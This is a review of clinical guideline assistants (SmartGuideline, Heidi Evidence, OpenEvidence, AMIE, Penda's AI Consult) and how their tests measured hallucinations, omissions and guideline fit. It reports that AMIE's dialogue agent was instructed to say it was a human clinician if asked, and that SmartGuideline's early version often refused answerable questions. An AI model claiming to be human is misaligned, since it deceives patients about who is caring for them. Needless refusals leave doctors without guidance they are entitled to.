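- **National first.** The assistant answers pivmecillinam or fosfomycin. LSCFT's *Antimicrobial prescribing guidance managing common infection* shows a version of this policy at an NHS trust in Lancashire and South Cumbria, which follows national guidance unless local microbiology advice says otherwise. This spares a trust from writing everything itself, but the assistant still has to know about the local exceptions.
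- **Both, with the difference marked.** The assistant gives the hospital's choice and adds that NICE restricts trimethoprim after recent use. The doctor can then ask the microbiologist a precise question.

Showing both the local and NICE advice is best for this patient, because the difference depends on a fact about her that the local advice ignores. If the assistant did this for every small difference in wording, doctors would soon stop reading the notes. Software also can't tell whether a hospital departed from NICE on purpose, so the people who write the local guideline would have to record their reasons, such as "trimethoprim resistance here is below our limit", for the assistant to display.

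Guideline documents often give little help in deciding which of them takes precedence. Lounsbury, Dunsmure and colleagues reviewed 40 national, regional and local documents on antibiotics in sepsis from six hospital systems in England, and found it unclear how the three levels relate to each other. If the guidelines don't state an order of precedence, a developer who sets one is making a clinical decision that the hospital's infection team should make instead.

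### Who keeps local guidelines current

In an English hospital, infection doctors and a specialist pharmacist usually draft the antibiotic guideline, and a committee responsible for medicines or antibiotic use approves it. The drafters weigh national guidelines, local resistance data and NHS targets for cutting the use of certain antibiotics. For other conditions, the department that treats them usually drafts the guideline. If the hospital has an assistant, somebody must also replace the text in its corpus when a guideline changes and check that the new version has converted properly. At UCLH the researchers cleaned the converted text by hand, which is manageable for 25 short guidelines but would be a lot of work for a hospital's whole collection.

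Antibiotic advice can change substantially within a few years. When Pan and colleagues returned to the 51 trusts after two to three years, 107 of the 357 recommendations (30%) had changed. An assistant still using the first set would have given outdated advice on those 107. Two trusts had withdrawn their recommendation for sepsis of unknown source without replacing it, so an old copy would still have listed antibiotics that the trust no longer endorsed.

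A local guideline normally has a review date, but it tends to stay on the intranet after that date until someone replaces it, and doctors go on using it. There seems to be no published count of overdue hospital guidelines. An overdue guideline may still be right, and a national one hasn't necessarily been reviewed more recently. NICE, for example, last reviewed its urinary infection guideline in April 2019 and will do so again only if new evidence is likely to change it.

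Automatically deleting overdue guidelines could make matters worse. In a system like UCLH's, which always picks the closest remaining topic, a question on the deleted guideline's topic would get an answer from a different guideline. It would be safer to keep the text, show its review date above the answer and alert the department that wrote it. If the department withdraws the guideline, the assistant could fall back on NICE and notify the doctor. The hospital would need to name a person to receive the alerts, since the hospital has legal duties of its own once it puts the assistant into use.

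## SmartGuideline: from a regulator's test to an international product

SmartGuideline is an assistant that answers doctors' questions from NICE and BNF content. AutoMedica, a British start-up founded by clinicians, tested it in early 2025 in a programme run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, including some software. In February 2026 the Australian company Heidi bought AutoMedica and launched its own assistant, Heidi Evidence, for clinicians in many countries. Unlike a hospital's assistant, which follows one set of local guidelines, a product sold internationally needs a way to determine whose guidance applies to each question.

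### A graph of NICE and BNF content

AutoMedica obtained test licences from NICE, from Pharmaceutical Press, which publishes the BNF, and from Medusa, a database on injectable medicines. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the corpus held NICE's guidelines, knowledge summaries, patient leaflets and a selection of the BNF's entries on medicines. This made it broader than the University College London corpus.

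AutoMedica calls its search method Tree-anchored Graph-RAG. A knowledge graph stores items such as recommendations, conditions and drugs, along with the links between them. The software can follow a link to a passage that a search for similar wording would miss. For the 82-year-old woman with high blood pressure, a link could lead from NICE's target for people of 80 and over to the separate one for people with kidney disease. The "tree" is probably the guideline's hierarchy of headings and lists, which would help keep each recommendation together with the description of the patients it covers.

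That is a guess from the name, because the method is proprietary. In its two accounts of the test, the MHRA doesn't explain what the links represent, who checked them or how the graph changes when NICE updates a guideline. The system cites its source documents and declines to answer if it finds nothing relevant. The early version always chose the most probable next word (greedy decoding), which makes answers more repeatable.

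### Two rounds against ChatGPT-4o

The test took place in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies try out real products under supervision so that the regulator can find gaps in its rules. Companies applied to test forty products in the pilot phase, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Five products joined and four finished. Taking part did not mean that a product was approved. The MHRA has since published the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which covers a further round of products.

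Doctors licensed in the UK each received a random question from NICE guidance or the BNF. They answered it with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without being told which, although differences in style may have revealed which system they were using. Human reviewers then checked every answer. They classed a hallucination as major if it could influence diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise.

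An omission here meant that the system either produced no answer or said it lacked information that was available. An answer that gave three of four risk factors would not have counted as an omission, although incomplete answers like this were the main safety problem in the University College London study.

| Round | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
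| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer. Because of its strict safety rules, it handled small differences in wording poorly. It also searched only NICE guidelines, although many questions were about drugs. It improved once AutoMedica added BNF data, and by the second round it had about as many omissions as ChatGPT-4o.

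The number of answers in the first round is uncertain. The pilot report gives 413 for SmartGuideline, but the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives 333, with the same 35 omissions. Adding the other system's 80 answers to 333 makes 413, so the pilot report may have used the total for both systems as SmartGuideline's figure. If so, the early version failed to answer 10.5% of questions, and its hallucination score is still zero.

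### How much zero in 436 can show

A system that hallucinated in 0.7% of its answers would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of giving 436 answers without a hallucination. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to roughly 0.7%. Even that upper limit is far below ChatGPT-4o's 5.3%, so SmartGuideline's advantage in this test is real.

The kinds of error matter more than the total. Of ChatGPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, 12 contained correct information that the source material did not support, seven contained factual errors and eight cited the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one category. ChatGPT-4o did not have the source material, so it was likely to include information not found there. Its hallucination rate falls to 1.6% if only factual errors are counted. A gap of seven factual errors to zero would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.015),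 but it is much smaller than the gap in total hallucinations. Wrong citations are also a fault, because a doctor can't use them to check the answer.

ChatGPT-4o was also a weak baseline. It dates from 2024 and answered from its training alone, so the test compares an assistant that has the guidelines with one that doesn't. The test can't show that AutoMedica's graph works better than ordinary RAG. That would require a third set of answers, generated by the same language model AutoMedica used, with a standard search over the same documents.

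*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* comes closer to a fair design. It tested several models, each with and without retrieval, on questions about a German guideline in mouth and jaw surgery. With retrieval, hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%, as judged by software. Accuracy improved mostly in the weaker models, while the gains for the strong ones were small or statistically insignificant. Ordinary retrieval can evidently remove most hallucinations, so any added benefit from a graph would have to come from reducing the few that remain or from answering questions that need several guidelines.

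The questions came from NICE and BNF text, so the test also provides little evidence of how SmartGuideline handles questions that neither source can answer. It is supposed to refuse them, which the Oxford antibiotic chatbot often failed to do. The pilot report names the rate of accurate answers as the main measure of efficacy but gives no figure for it.

### The risk of a missing answer

The pilot report treats an omission as carrying no clinical risk, on the grounds that a doctor who receives no information can't act on it. It calculates risk by multiplying scores for likelihood and severity, following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices. SmartGuideline scored 2 for the likelihood of an omission and 1 for its severity, giving 2, or low risk. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 on both measures because of its hallucinations, giving 9, or high risk.

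SmartGuideline got its low score partly because the report found no hallucinations and then rated their severity as 1, the lowest score. But severity measures how bad an error would be if it happened, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it is rare. The report combines the highest likelihood with the highest severity across both kinds of error. If SmartGuideline's hallucinations had the same severity as ChatGPT-4o's, this rule would raise its score from 2 to 6. The rule is rather crude, since it can pair the likelihood of one kind of error with the severity of the other. With the same assumed severity, scoring hallucinations separately would give 3.

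Missing answers can also do harm. One of SmartGuideline's failures concerned venous leg ulcers, slow-healing wounds caused by poor circulation in the veins. The later version answered well when asked for signs that a patient needed referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A GP could easily use either phrase. One who got no answer might conclude that NICE had no criteria and keep treating a patient who should see a specialist.

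Experts at an MHRA workshop in February 2025 argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially when the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. A doctor can see that an answer is blank and, given time, open the guideline. In that respect, the report is right that SmartGuideline's omissions are safer than a missing warning inside a fluent answer. But the study did not count missing warnings of that kind, so the report's risk score leaves them out. A refusal worded "I could not find this" is also safer than one that suggests no guidance exists.

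### Ten runs of each question

AutoMedica also ran 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether the answers stayed the same. The answers scored 0.58 (BLEU) and 0.69 (ROUGE) on measures that compare words and phrases, where identical texts score 1, and 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning. The MHRA concludes that most of the variation was in phrasing, which is plausible, but it goes too far in its summary by calling the outputs "deterministic", since deterministic outputs would have been identical.

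Two long medical answers can score as nearly the same in meaning even if they differ only in a dose of 5 mg or 50 mg, or in one "not". A high similarity score is therefore limited reassurance that the advice is consistent. A more useful check would extract the drug, dose, duration and strength of recommendation from each answer and count the disagreements. Repeating an identical question also can't reveal the fault in the leg ulcer example, which appeared when the wording changed.

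Nineteen trainee GPs from Surrey then tried the system with real clinical questions. All those who rated a subset of its answers found them at least moderately supported by clinical consensus, and 83% found them at least moderately well explained. However, 28% saw some potential for bias, mainly because they felt that the guidelines did not always represent diverse populations. The percentages are consistent with 18 raters rather than 19, and ratings from such a small group are better evidence of first impressions than of safety.

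The trainees also wanted shorter answers and a clear sign of whether advice was national or local. In earlier sessions, 30 health professionals from Imperial College London and its hospital trust had said a tool must include the trust's own guidance to be truly useful, but SmartGuideline's corpus held only national guidance.

### What Heidi built after the purchase

Heidi's main product is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. On 24 February 2026, the company announced its purchase of AutoMedica and the launch of Heidi Evidence. Heidi (2026) named NICE, BMJ Group, the medicines information suppliers MIMS and Vidal, HealthPathways and EMGuidance among its partners. It said AutoMedica's framework would "underpin" Evidence, which runs partly on Anthropic's Claude models.

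None of this establishes that Evidence uses AutoMedica's graph. Evidence serves many countries and has different sources, which can include journals and health websites as well as guidelines. The Airlock result is for SmartGuideline as it was in February 2025, so it doesn't measure how well Evidence performs. By Heidi's count, clinicians had asked Evidence nearly 12.3 million questions by October 2026, so even one serious error per 1,000 answers would mean about 12,300 serious errors.

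Heidi offers a restricted version of Evidence in the UK and EU, which it describes as a "non-medical-device product" for information, research and education. Users there can't link it to a patient's record, and it can't read the consultation in progress, because Heidi accepts that using patient context this way would be clinical decision support and would require classification as a medical device. The same help page rules out treatment recommendations and dosing guidance as intended uses in the UK. Yet *Query with Evidence*, Heidi's general user guide, lists "treatment decisions" and dosing checks among the tool's uses, so a British doctor who read only that guide would get the wrong idea of its intended uses in the UK.

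NHS accounts still have no access to Evidence, according to Heidi's help pages. IT Brief UK's *Heidi buys AutoMedica, launches new clinical AI tools* (2026) reported that Evidence would start in private clinics, with an NHS rollout expected to follow. The exclusion doesn't apply to Heidi's scribe, and in July 2026 NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier of AI for clinical documentation, as Robinson reported in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (2026).

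### Choosing whose guidance applies

American guidance recommends a statin for the 46-year-old woman with diabetes in the Google test, but NICE's guidance does not. If a doctor at a private clinic in Leeds asks an international product about her, the software needs some way to choose NICE's guidance.

It could rely on a setting. Heidi lets users choose a guideline region, and a team's administrator can set a default for everyone. A setting is easy to understand and check, but people have to keep it up to date. A doctor who moves from Sydney to Leeds and forgets to change it will keep getting Australian advice. A company with clinics in London and Dublin could impose one country's guidance on both. Even a correct setting of "UK" may be too broad, since a doctor in Glasgow should usually start with SIGN.

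The software could take the country from the device or the network, which would update automatically when the doctor moved, but both can mislead. A doctor from Leeds might look up a patient while on holiday in Florida, or work through a hospital network that connects to the internet in another country. The region where a user opened an account is more stable but can be years out of date. Heidi uses the account region to decide which features are legal for a user and keeps it separate from the guideline region. That seems sensible, because a British doctor may have good reason to read an American guideline, but British device law still applies whichever guideline region the doctor chooses.

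Licences can override either choice. Publishers sell their content by country, so software may identify a patient as being in England and still have no right to use the relevant English source. Heidi lists BMJ Best Practice as a partner source for Australia, Canada and the UK, Vidal for Germany, France and Spain, and HealthPathways for Australia and New Zealand. That list omits NICE and the BNF, but Heidi's page on the UK and EU includes both as premium sources on paid plans. A clinic should therefore check what its plan includes before relying on Evidence for British doses. According to Heidi, colleagues may see different citations depending on their region, plan, chosen sources and the timing of updates.

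If local guidance is unavailable, Evidence "may surface broader international sources". This is reasonable for a rare disease on which no British body has published. It is riskier when British guidance exists but the product has no licence for it, because the doctor may not notice the substitution. The Lille and Google tests suggest that the replacement would often be American. The product should label any answer based on foreign guidance at the top and give the reason, because the doctor should respond differently when no British guideline exists than when one exists but their plan does not include it.

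A patient's record may be the best evidence of where care is taking place, because it names the clinic and its drug names and units usually fit the country. It also includes the age and kidney function on which many recommendations depend. But a record can contain documents from other countries, such as a letter from a Spanish hospital with a Spanish drug plan, or an American laboratory result in different units. Heidi can't use records this way in the UK and EU because it has switched off record linking there.

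Language is a poor substitute for any of these. Heidi's comparison *OpenEvidence Alternative* (Estrellas, 2026) describes Evidence as pairing the user's language with regional sources, so that a doctor in France gets French guidelines. But a French-speaking user could also be in Belgium or Quebec, and an English-speaking user could be in any of dozens of countries.

The software should normally follow the guidelines of the country where the patient receives care. In a workable design, each clinic would set its own country, and the software would show that country above every answer and let the doctor change it for a single question. If the patient's record or the question suggested a different country, the software would ask the doctor which one to use. Nobody seems to have compared these methods, although pairs of conflicting guidelines like those in the Lille study would make this fairly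 easy.

Once the country is chosen, the software must still rank that country's guidance against other sources. Estrellas says Evidence ranks peer-reviewed research first, regional guidelines second and health authorities' web pages third. For the 82-year-old woman, that order could put the SPRINT trial above the NICE target that takes SPRINT into account. Local protocols rank above generic international guidance, but the doctor can't ask for guidelines alone because Heidi's current menu combines guidelines and journals in one option. Users could previously select them separately.

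A clinic can get round this by uploading its own guidelines and selecting only that library. *Query with Evidence* promises that answers will come only from the selected sources. The clinic then has to replace each document when it changes, as hospitals with local assistants already do.

### Heidi's tests and independent ones

Heidi publishes the measures it uses to test Evidence, but not the results. Its evaluation page lists 15, including faithfulness to the cited pages, factual correctness, completeness and the likely harm if a doctor followed the answer. Another is whether answers stay consistent when a question is reworded, which is the right check for the leg ulcer problem. None covers whether the advice fits the user's country. Under "Source Authoritativeness", Heidi counts both NICE and the American Heart Association as guideline-quality, so an answer for a patient in Leeds could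 apparently score well while citing American guidelines.

The company argues that a single figure, such as a 2% hallucination rate, doesn't show how serious the errors are or how well the test detects them. This is a fair point, as the Airlock results illustrate, but it doesn't justify publishing no figures. Heidi could report serious errors separately, by country, and state how many questions were asked and how the answers were marked. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether Evidence is better or worse than SmartGuideline was.

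No independent test of Heidi Evidence appears to have been published. Researchers have tested some of its competitors, especially OpenEvidence, an American assistant for clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for accuracy, completeness, usefulness, quality of sources and ease of checking. None of these ratings measures how well answers fit a particular country's guidelines.

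NOHARM, a benchmark from Stanford and Harvard, covers more than 4,000 expert-reviewed clinical decisions. The medical information company AMBOSS reports in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its own assistant came first in the July 2026 edition, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. Heidi is not among the products AMBOSS names.

### OpenEvidence and the British market

OpenEvidence draws on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, the publisher Wiley and the PubMed index of research, as well as clinical guidelines. Estrellas, writing for a competitor, considers these sources a strong fit for American questions. Heidi's list of partners has more national medicines references and care pathways, which are closer to what a doctor needs when choosing which drug to prescribe locally. OpenEvidence also requires an American professional identifier for access, so its users are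 much more likely to be American than Heidi's are to be British.

British doctors can't currently use OpenEvidence. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reported in spring 2026 that the company had withdrawn from both markets, citing "regulatory uncertainty" over the treatment of AI systems. The EU's AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it can't fully explain the British withdrawal. Heidi faced the same UK device rules and stayed in the market by removing patient context. In October 2026 Estrellas still described OpenEvidence as blocked in the UK and EU, with no public date for its return.

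The company is growing elsewhere. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 4 December 2026) reported that the company was offering hospitals free connections to their electronic records. In September, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* (Landi, 2026) described plans to reach doctors in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia. The company will face the same choice of guidance there as Heidi, and American recommendations may require drugs, scanners or laboratory tests that a clinic does not have.

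## Google's AMIE tested against UK guidance

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, interviews the patient itself, suggests a diagnosis and plans treatment over several visits, whereas SmartGuideline and the hospital assistants answer a doctor's questions. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in text chats with actors playing patients, using guidance from NICE and BMJ Best Practice. They ran the study in November 2024. For the final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, they collected three specialist ratings per case instead of one, and the extra ratings changed some of the results.

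### One part talks, the other plans

A patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds, but working through several guidelines takes longer. Google therefore split AMIE into two parts, both built on its Gemini models.

The dialogue agent talks to the patient. For each message, it plans what to ask or explain, drafts a reply and revises it. It also keeps a summary of the patient and a list of possible diagnoses, which carry over to the next visit. It is instructed to say that it is a human clinician if anyone asks, which would be unacceptable in a clinic but was presumably meant to keep the actors from knowing who was replying.

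The management agent writes the care plan in the background. A full run takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. The dialogue agent has the whole transcript and can adjust its replies in the meantime. Specialists rated the final plan, which the management agent writes when the visit ends, using everything the patient has said.

### Choosing whole guidelines

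The corpus held 527 NICE documents and 100 BMJ Best Practice topics, 10.5 million tokens in all. The model could read at most 2 million at once, so AMIE still has to search. Unlike the University College London system, which retrieves chunks, it retrieves whole documents:

1. In advance, a model writes an abstract of each guideline, covering the patients, conditions, tests and treatments it deals with. Software turns the titles and abstracts into embeddings.
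2. For each case, the management agent writes up to five search queries. The software ranks the NICE and BMJ documents separately and takes the next best from each in turn, up to 256,000 tokens. This comes to about six documents on average.
3. Meanwhile, the model writes four draft plans from the patient's details alone.
4. In a final step, the model reads the drafts and the full guidelines together and merges them into one plan with citations.

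This design should help with the 82-year-old woman with high blood pressure, because the model receives the targets for people under and over 80 together, under their headings. If she also has kidney disease, the model can read both guidelines together. On 20 separate practice scenarios, the search found more than 90% of the guidelines it was supposed to find, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model then used the right sentence from hundreds of pages.

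AMIE can cite only documents it has retrieved, so it can't invent a title. But in a published example, a plan for a man who may have a phaeochromocytoma (a rare adrenal tumour that raises blood pressure), the citations point to whole documents. The plan cites BMJ's topic on the tumour five times but leaves out genetic testing, which one of *Nature*'s referees found in BMJ's guidance. Having the whole guideline in the prompt evidently does not prevent omissions. The researchers accepted the referee's criticism and noted the gap beside the example.

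### A hundred patients, three visits each

Clinical teams in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios covering 50 conditions, from asthma to Parkinson's disease. Each condition had two scenarios, one of which was harder because the patient had a second illness, gave inconsistent information, or both. The teams based each scenario on one NICE document and one BMJ topic, which also supplied the reference plan for each visit.

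The same actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. The three visits took place a day or two apart, though the scenario might cover months. Symptoms and test results changed between visits. After each visit, AMIE and the doctor both filled in a form with their diagnoses, the guidelines that applied and a plan. The doctors could search the same corpus, reread earlier transcripts and, once the chat had ended, spend as long as they liked on the guidelines.

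Three specialists then rated each case without knowing which plan was AMIE's. The table gives the percentage of plans rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first and the doctors' second. The figures come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
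| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Treatments aligned with guidelines | 91 / 78 | 93 / 75 | 97 / 79 |
| Investigations aligned with guidelines | 91 / 77 | 94 / 76 | 93 / 82 |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |
| No conflict with guidelines, or a justified one | 88 / 81 | 86 / 82 | 85 / 83 |

The researchers compared AMIE with the doctors on 15 measures at each of the three visits. AMIE was significantly better in 26 of the 45 comparisons, and the doctors were significantly better in none. In the table, the differences in the last two rows are not significant, and the difference in errors is significant only at the third visit.

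The researchers published p-values for these ratings but no confidence intervals, so the intervals here are rough calculations from their counts. At the first visit, AMIE led by 23 points on overall appropriateness (95% confidence interval 14 to 32), by 34 points on precision of treatment (23 to 44) and by 13 points on alignment of treatment (4 to 22). The true uncertainty is larger, because each doctor handled about five cases and a few weak doctors could have lowered several scores each.

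Palepu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" to the doctors. That term normally means that a result stayed within a margin fixed in advance, but they give no margin and describe only tests for a difference. The missing margin matters little where AMIE was clearly ahead, but without it the study doesn't formally establish that AMIE was as good as the doctors at avoiding conflicts with guidelines.

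AMIE's largest lead was on precision, which means specifying details such as the antibiotic, dose and duration rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". The doctors typed their plans as free text, whereas in a clinic the ordering software often fills in doses and a pharmacist checks them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much the doctors were willing to type.

One referee also doubted the quality of the doctors' consultations. After reading two sample cases, the referee complained that one doctor had jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without further questions. The referee also tried AMIE and thought it behaved like a medical student, asking many questions with little sense of which ones mattered. The researchers agreed to release all the scenarios and AMIE's side of the study, but said releasing all the doctors' responses would need a new contract with each doctor.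 Outsiders therefore can't check most of the doctors' responses that AMIE was compared with.

### UK guidance, but no UK doctors

Eleven of the doctors practised in Canada and ten in India, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), the *Nature* version. Of the 30 specialist raters, 15 were in India and 15 in North America. UK guidance was therefore not the usual standard for the doctors or, judging by their locations, for the raters.

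A doctor in Toronto who treated a patient correctly under Canadian guidelines could lose marks for departing from NICE guidance. A referee asked whether the comparison was fair. The researchers replied that doctors outside the UK also use NICE and BMJ guidance and that those in the study had unlimited access to it, but they conceded that these doctors might not have known it well.

The doctors seem to have had little trouble finding the right guidelines. In the 2025 version, with one rater per case, AMIE chose applicable guidelines more often than the doctors at the first visit (92% against 76%). With three raters, the gap shrank to 91% against 87%, and the doctors were slightly ahead at the later visits. Yet only 75% to 79% of the doctors' treatment plans matched the guidelines. They may have skimmed long documents or kept to what they would do in their own countries. AMIE reads about six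 guidelines in little more than a minute, which no doctor can do between patients, so some of its advantage could carry over to practice. But a British GP who already knows NICE's advice has less to look up, and the study can't show that AMIE would do better than one.

The raters agreed well by the researchers' measure, with a kappa of 0.67 on overall use of guidelines and higher values elsewhere. However, this measured only whether raters agreed that AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor, so three raters could agree on that and still disagree about whether either plan followed NICE guidance.

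### BMJ Best Practice as the standard

BMJ Best Practice is not national guidance, and it relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce. Its publisher, BMJ Group, writes in *BMJ Best Practice* that Google used it to "develop, ground, and evaluate" AMIE, and presents this as a sign of its authority. This use also weakens the test, because the same documents supplied the cases, the text AMIE read and the marking standard. That overlap favours whoever stays closest to the text.

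Every scenario also had a matching NICE document and BMJ topic in the corpus, so the study didn't test AMIE on problems outside the corpus. The Oxford antibiotic chatbot often failed on such problems.

Raters judged alignment with "guidelines" in general, which is the bigger difficulty for a British health service. Where NICE and BMJ differ, a plan could follow BMJ, depart from NICE and still score well. An evaluation for NHS use would need to score alignment with NICE separately. Palepu and colleagues suggest that a clinic in a poorer country could swap in World Health Organization guidelines. The design makes that easy, but they tested only one corpus, so nobody knows whether AMIE's plans would change to match the new guidelines.

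### How much the guidelines added

Both AMIE and the doctors had the guidelines, so the main study can't separate the value of the guidelines from that of the model. The researchers ran two further experiments relevant to this question, both judged by language models.

The more direct test used the 20 practice scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether AMIE's plan or a reference plan written by clinicians followed the guidelines more closely. It chose AMIE's plan 82% of the time when AMIE had no guideline text and reasoned freely, 83% when AMIE reasoned in a fixed structure, and 94% when AMIE ran as the full system, with guidelines and four drafts.

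This is some evidence that the guidelines helped. But the last step added the drafts as well as the guidelines, so the 11 points can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. The 82% is also suspicious, because a plan written without the guidelines should not beat one written to match them four times out of five, especially on how well it follows them. The researchers acknowledge that such judges favour longer answers and text written by AI.

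The other experiment used software in place of human participants. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, played the patients and marked the consultations, but it didn't score the use of guidelines. It judged 72.3% of the plans from AMIE as tested to be appropriate, compared with 77.7% from the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Flash with a basic prompt. Google's extra training had made the model better at taking a history but worse at planning care, and the trained model scored 69.7% with the same basic prompt. Adding only the management agent raised this to 78.7%, but the full design, in which the dialogue agent also reasons in steps, lost most of that gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself scored 95.0% with a basic prompt and 93.7% with AMIE's two-part design, though it was marking its own work, which probably raised its scores.

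Another referee argued that these results undercut the case for such an elaborate design, and the researchers largely conceded. They added a discussion saying that better models may make parts of the design unnecessary and that the evaluation method is the lasting contribution. A hospital starting today would probably do better to give a current model the guidelines than to copy AMIE's training.

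### RxQA: questions from two national formularies

RxQA is a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, half from American drug labels (OpenFDA) and half from the British National Formulary (BNF). Each has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three primary care doctors in each country answered them, first from memory and then with the relevant formulary entry. AMIE had to find the entry itself, while the plain models received it. The table gives the percentage correct, with 95% confidence intervals.

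| | Doctors | AMIE as tested | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, from memory | 48.3 (42.3–53.7) | 59.0 (53.4–64.6) | 48.1 (42.3–53.7) | 73.1 (68.0–78.0) | 71.7 (66.6–76.8) |
| US, with formulary | 61.3 (55.5–66.5) | 72.0 (66.9–77.1) | 69.0 (63.8–74.2) | 74.7 (69.7–79.6) | 76.3 (71.2–80.8) |
| UK, from memory | 39.3 (33.5–44.5) | 44.3 (38.4–49.6) | 36.0 (30.6–41.4) | 58.4 (52.8–63.9) | not tested |
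| UK, with formulary | 52.7 (47.0–58.3) | 58.7 (53.1–64.2) | 57.9 (52.1–63.3) | 62.2 (56.5–67.5) | not tested |

Using the BNF raised AMIE's score by 14 points and the doctors' by 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 4 points, but its score without the BNF already matched AMIE's score with it. With the BNF, AMIE scored 6 points higher than the doctors, though the intervals overlap. Across both countries, AMIE with a formulary was clearly ahead on questions that pharmacists rated harder (57.9% to 47.8%), but its lead on the easier ones (73.8% to 67.4%) could be due to chance.

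Everyone scored lower on the UK questions. The sampling of drugs is a more likely explanation than models knowing American medicine better. The US questions drew on 300 commonly used drugs and 500 random ones, while the UK questions drew on 1,748 drugs, many of them obscure, and the researchers expected the UK questions to be harder. The doctors also did worse on them, and most of the gap remained when the right entry was supplied.

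Oddly, doctors and models given the right entry still got about four in ten UK questions wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly with the entry and incorrectly without it. Pharmacists then revised the questions and chose the answers, with one pharmacist per question. With the entry, the same model's score fell from 100% before the revisions to 57.9% on the finished UK set. The pharmacists must therefore have changed many questions or answers, and other pharmacists might have chosen differently in some cases. This makes RxQA more useful for comparing test-takers than for judging whether any of them prescribes safely.

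Google has published the US half of the questions. Licensing prevents it from publishing the UK (BNF) half or running it on other companies' models, which is why GPT-5 has no UK score. Anyone who wants the UK questions has to ask the BNF.

### Later work with real patients

Typed chat with actors leaves out most of what happens in a doctor's surgery, including the physical examination. Google has since tried AMIE in live video consultations, but those were simulated too (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

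*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE's use with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit while a doctor watched the conversation live, ready to step in. Their own doctor received the transcript and a summary before seeing them.

The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 98 chats on safety grounds, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats, and that the study had no comparison group. Blinded raters found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but the doctors could use the patient histories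 AMIE had taken, so the two sets of plans weren't independent.

The Boston study did not test how AMIE manages an illness over time. Its registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), excluded follow-up visits, along with pregnancy and psychiatric concerns. The study took place in the US, where NICE guidance is not the standard. No published study appears to have tested AMIE on patients in Britain, or its multi-visit plans on real patients anywhere.

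## Decision support adapted to Kenyan primary care

Clinicians in Nairobi have used an assistant adapted to Kenyan guidance with tens of thousands of real patients, whereas AMIE's test against UK guidance used actors. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around the city, built the assistant, AI Consult, to check its clinicians' decisions during each visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large study of AI Consult. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

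Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised one-year internship, provide most of the care at Penda. In 2019 and 2020, the company added simple decision trees to its electronic records, with reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to the relevant national guidelines rose from about 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. Ordinary software can therefore improve adherence substantially where someone has written out the rules, but the trees covered too few of the problems that patients bring, so Penda turned to a language model.

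### When the tool interrupts

AI Consult runs whenever a clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and clicks elsewhere. It sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. A green response appears as a tick, and a yellow one appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. A red response opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can keep her original decision.

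In one case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug, for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The stool test had found no parasites, so the tool showed red, and the clinician removed the drug.

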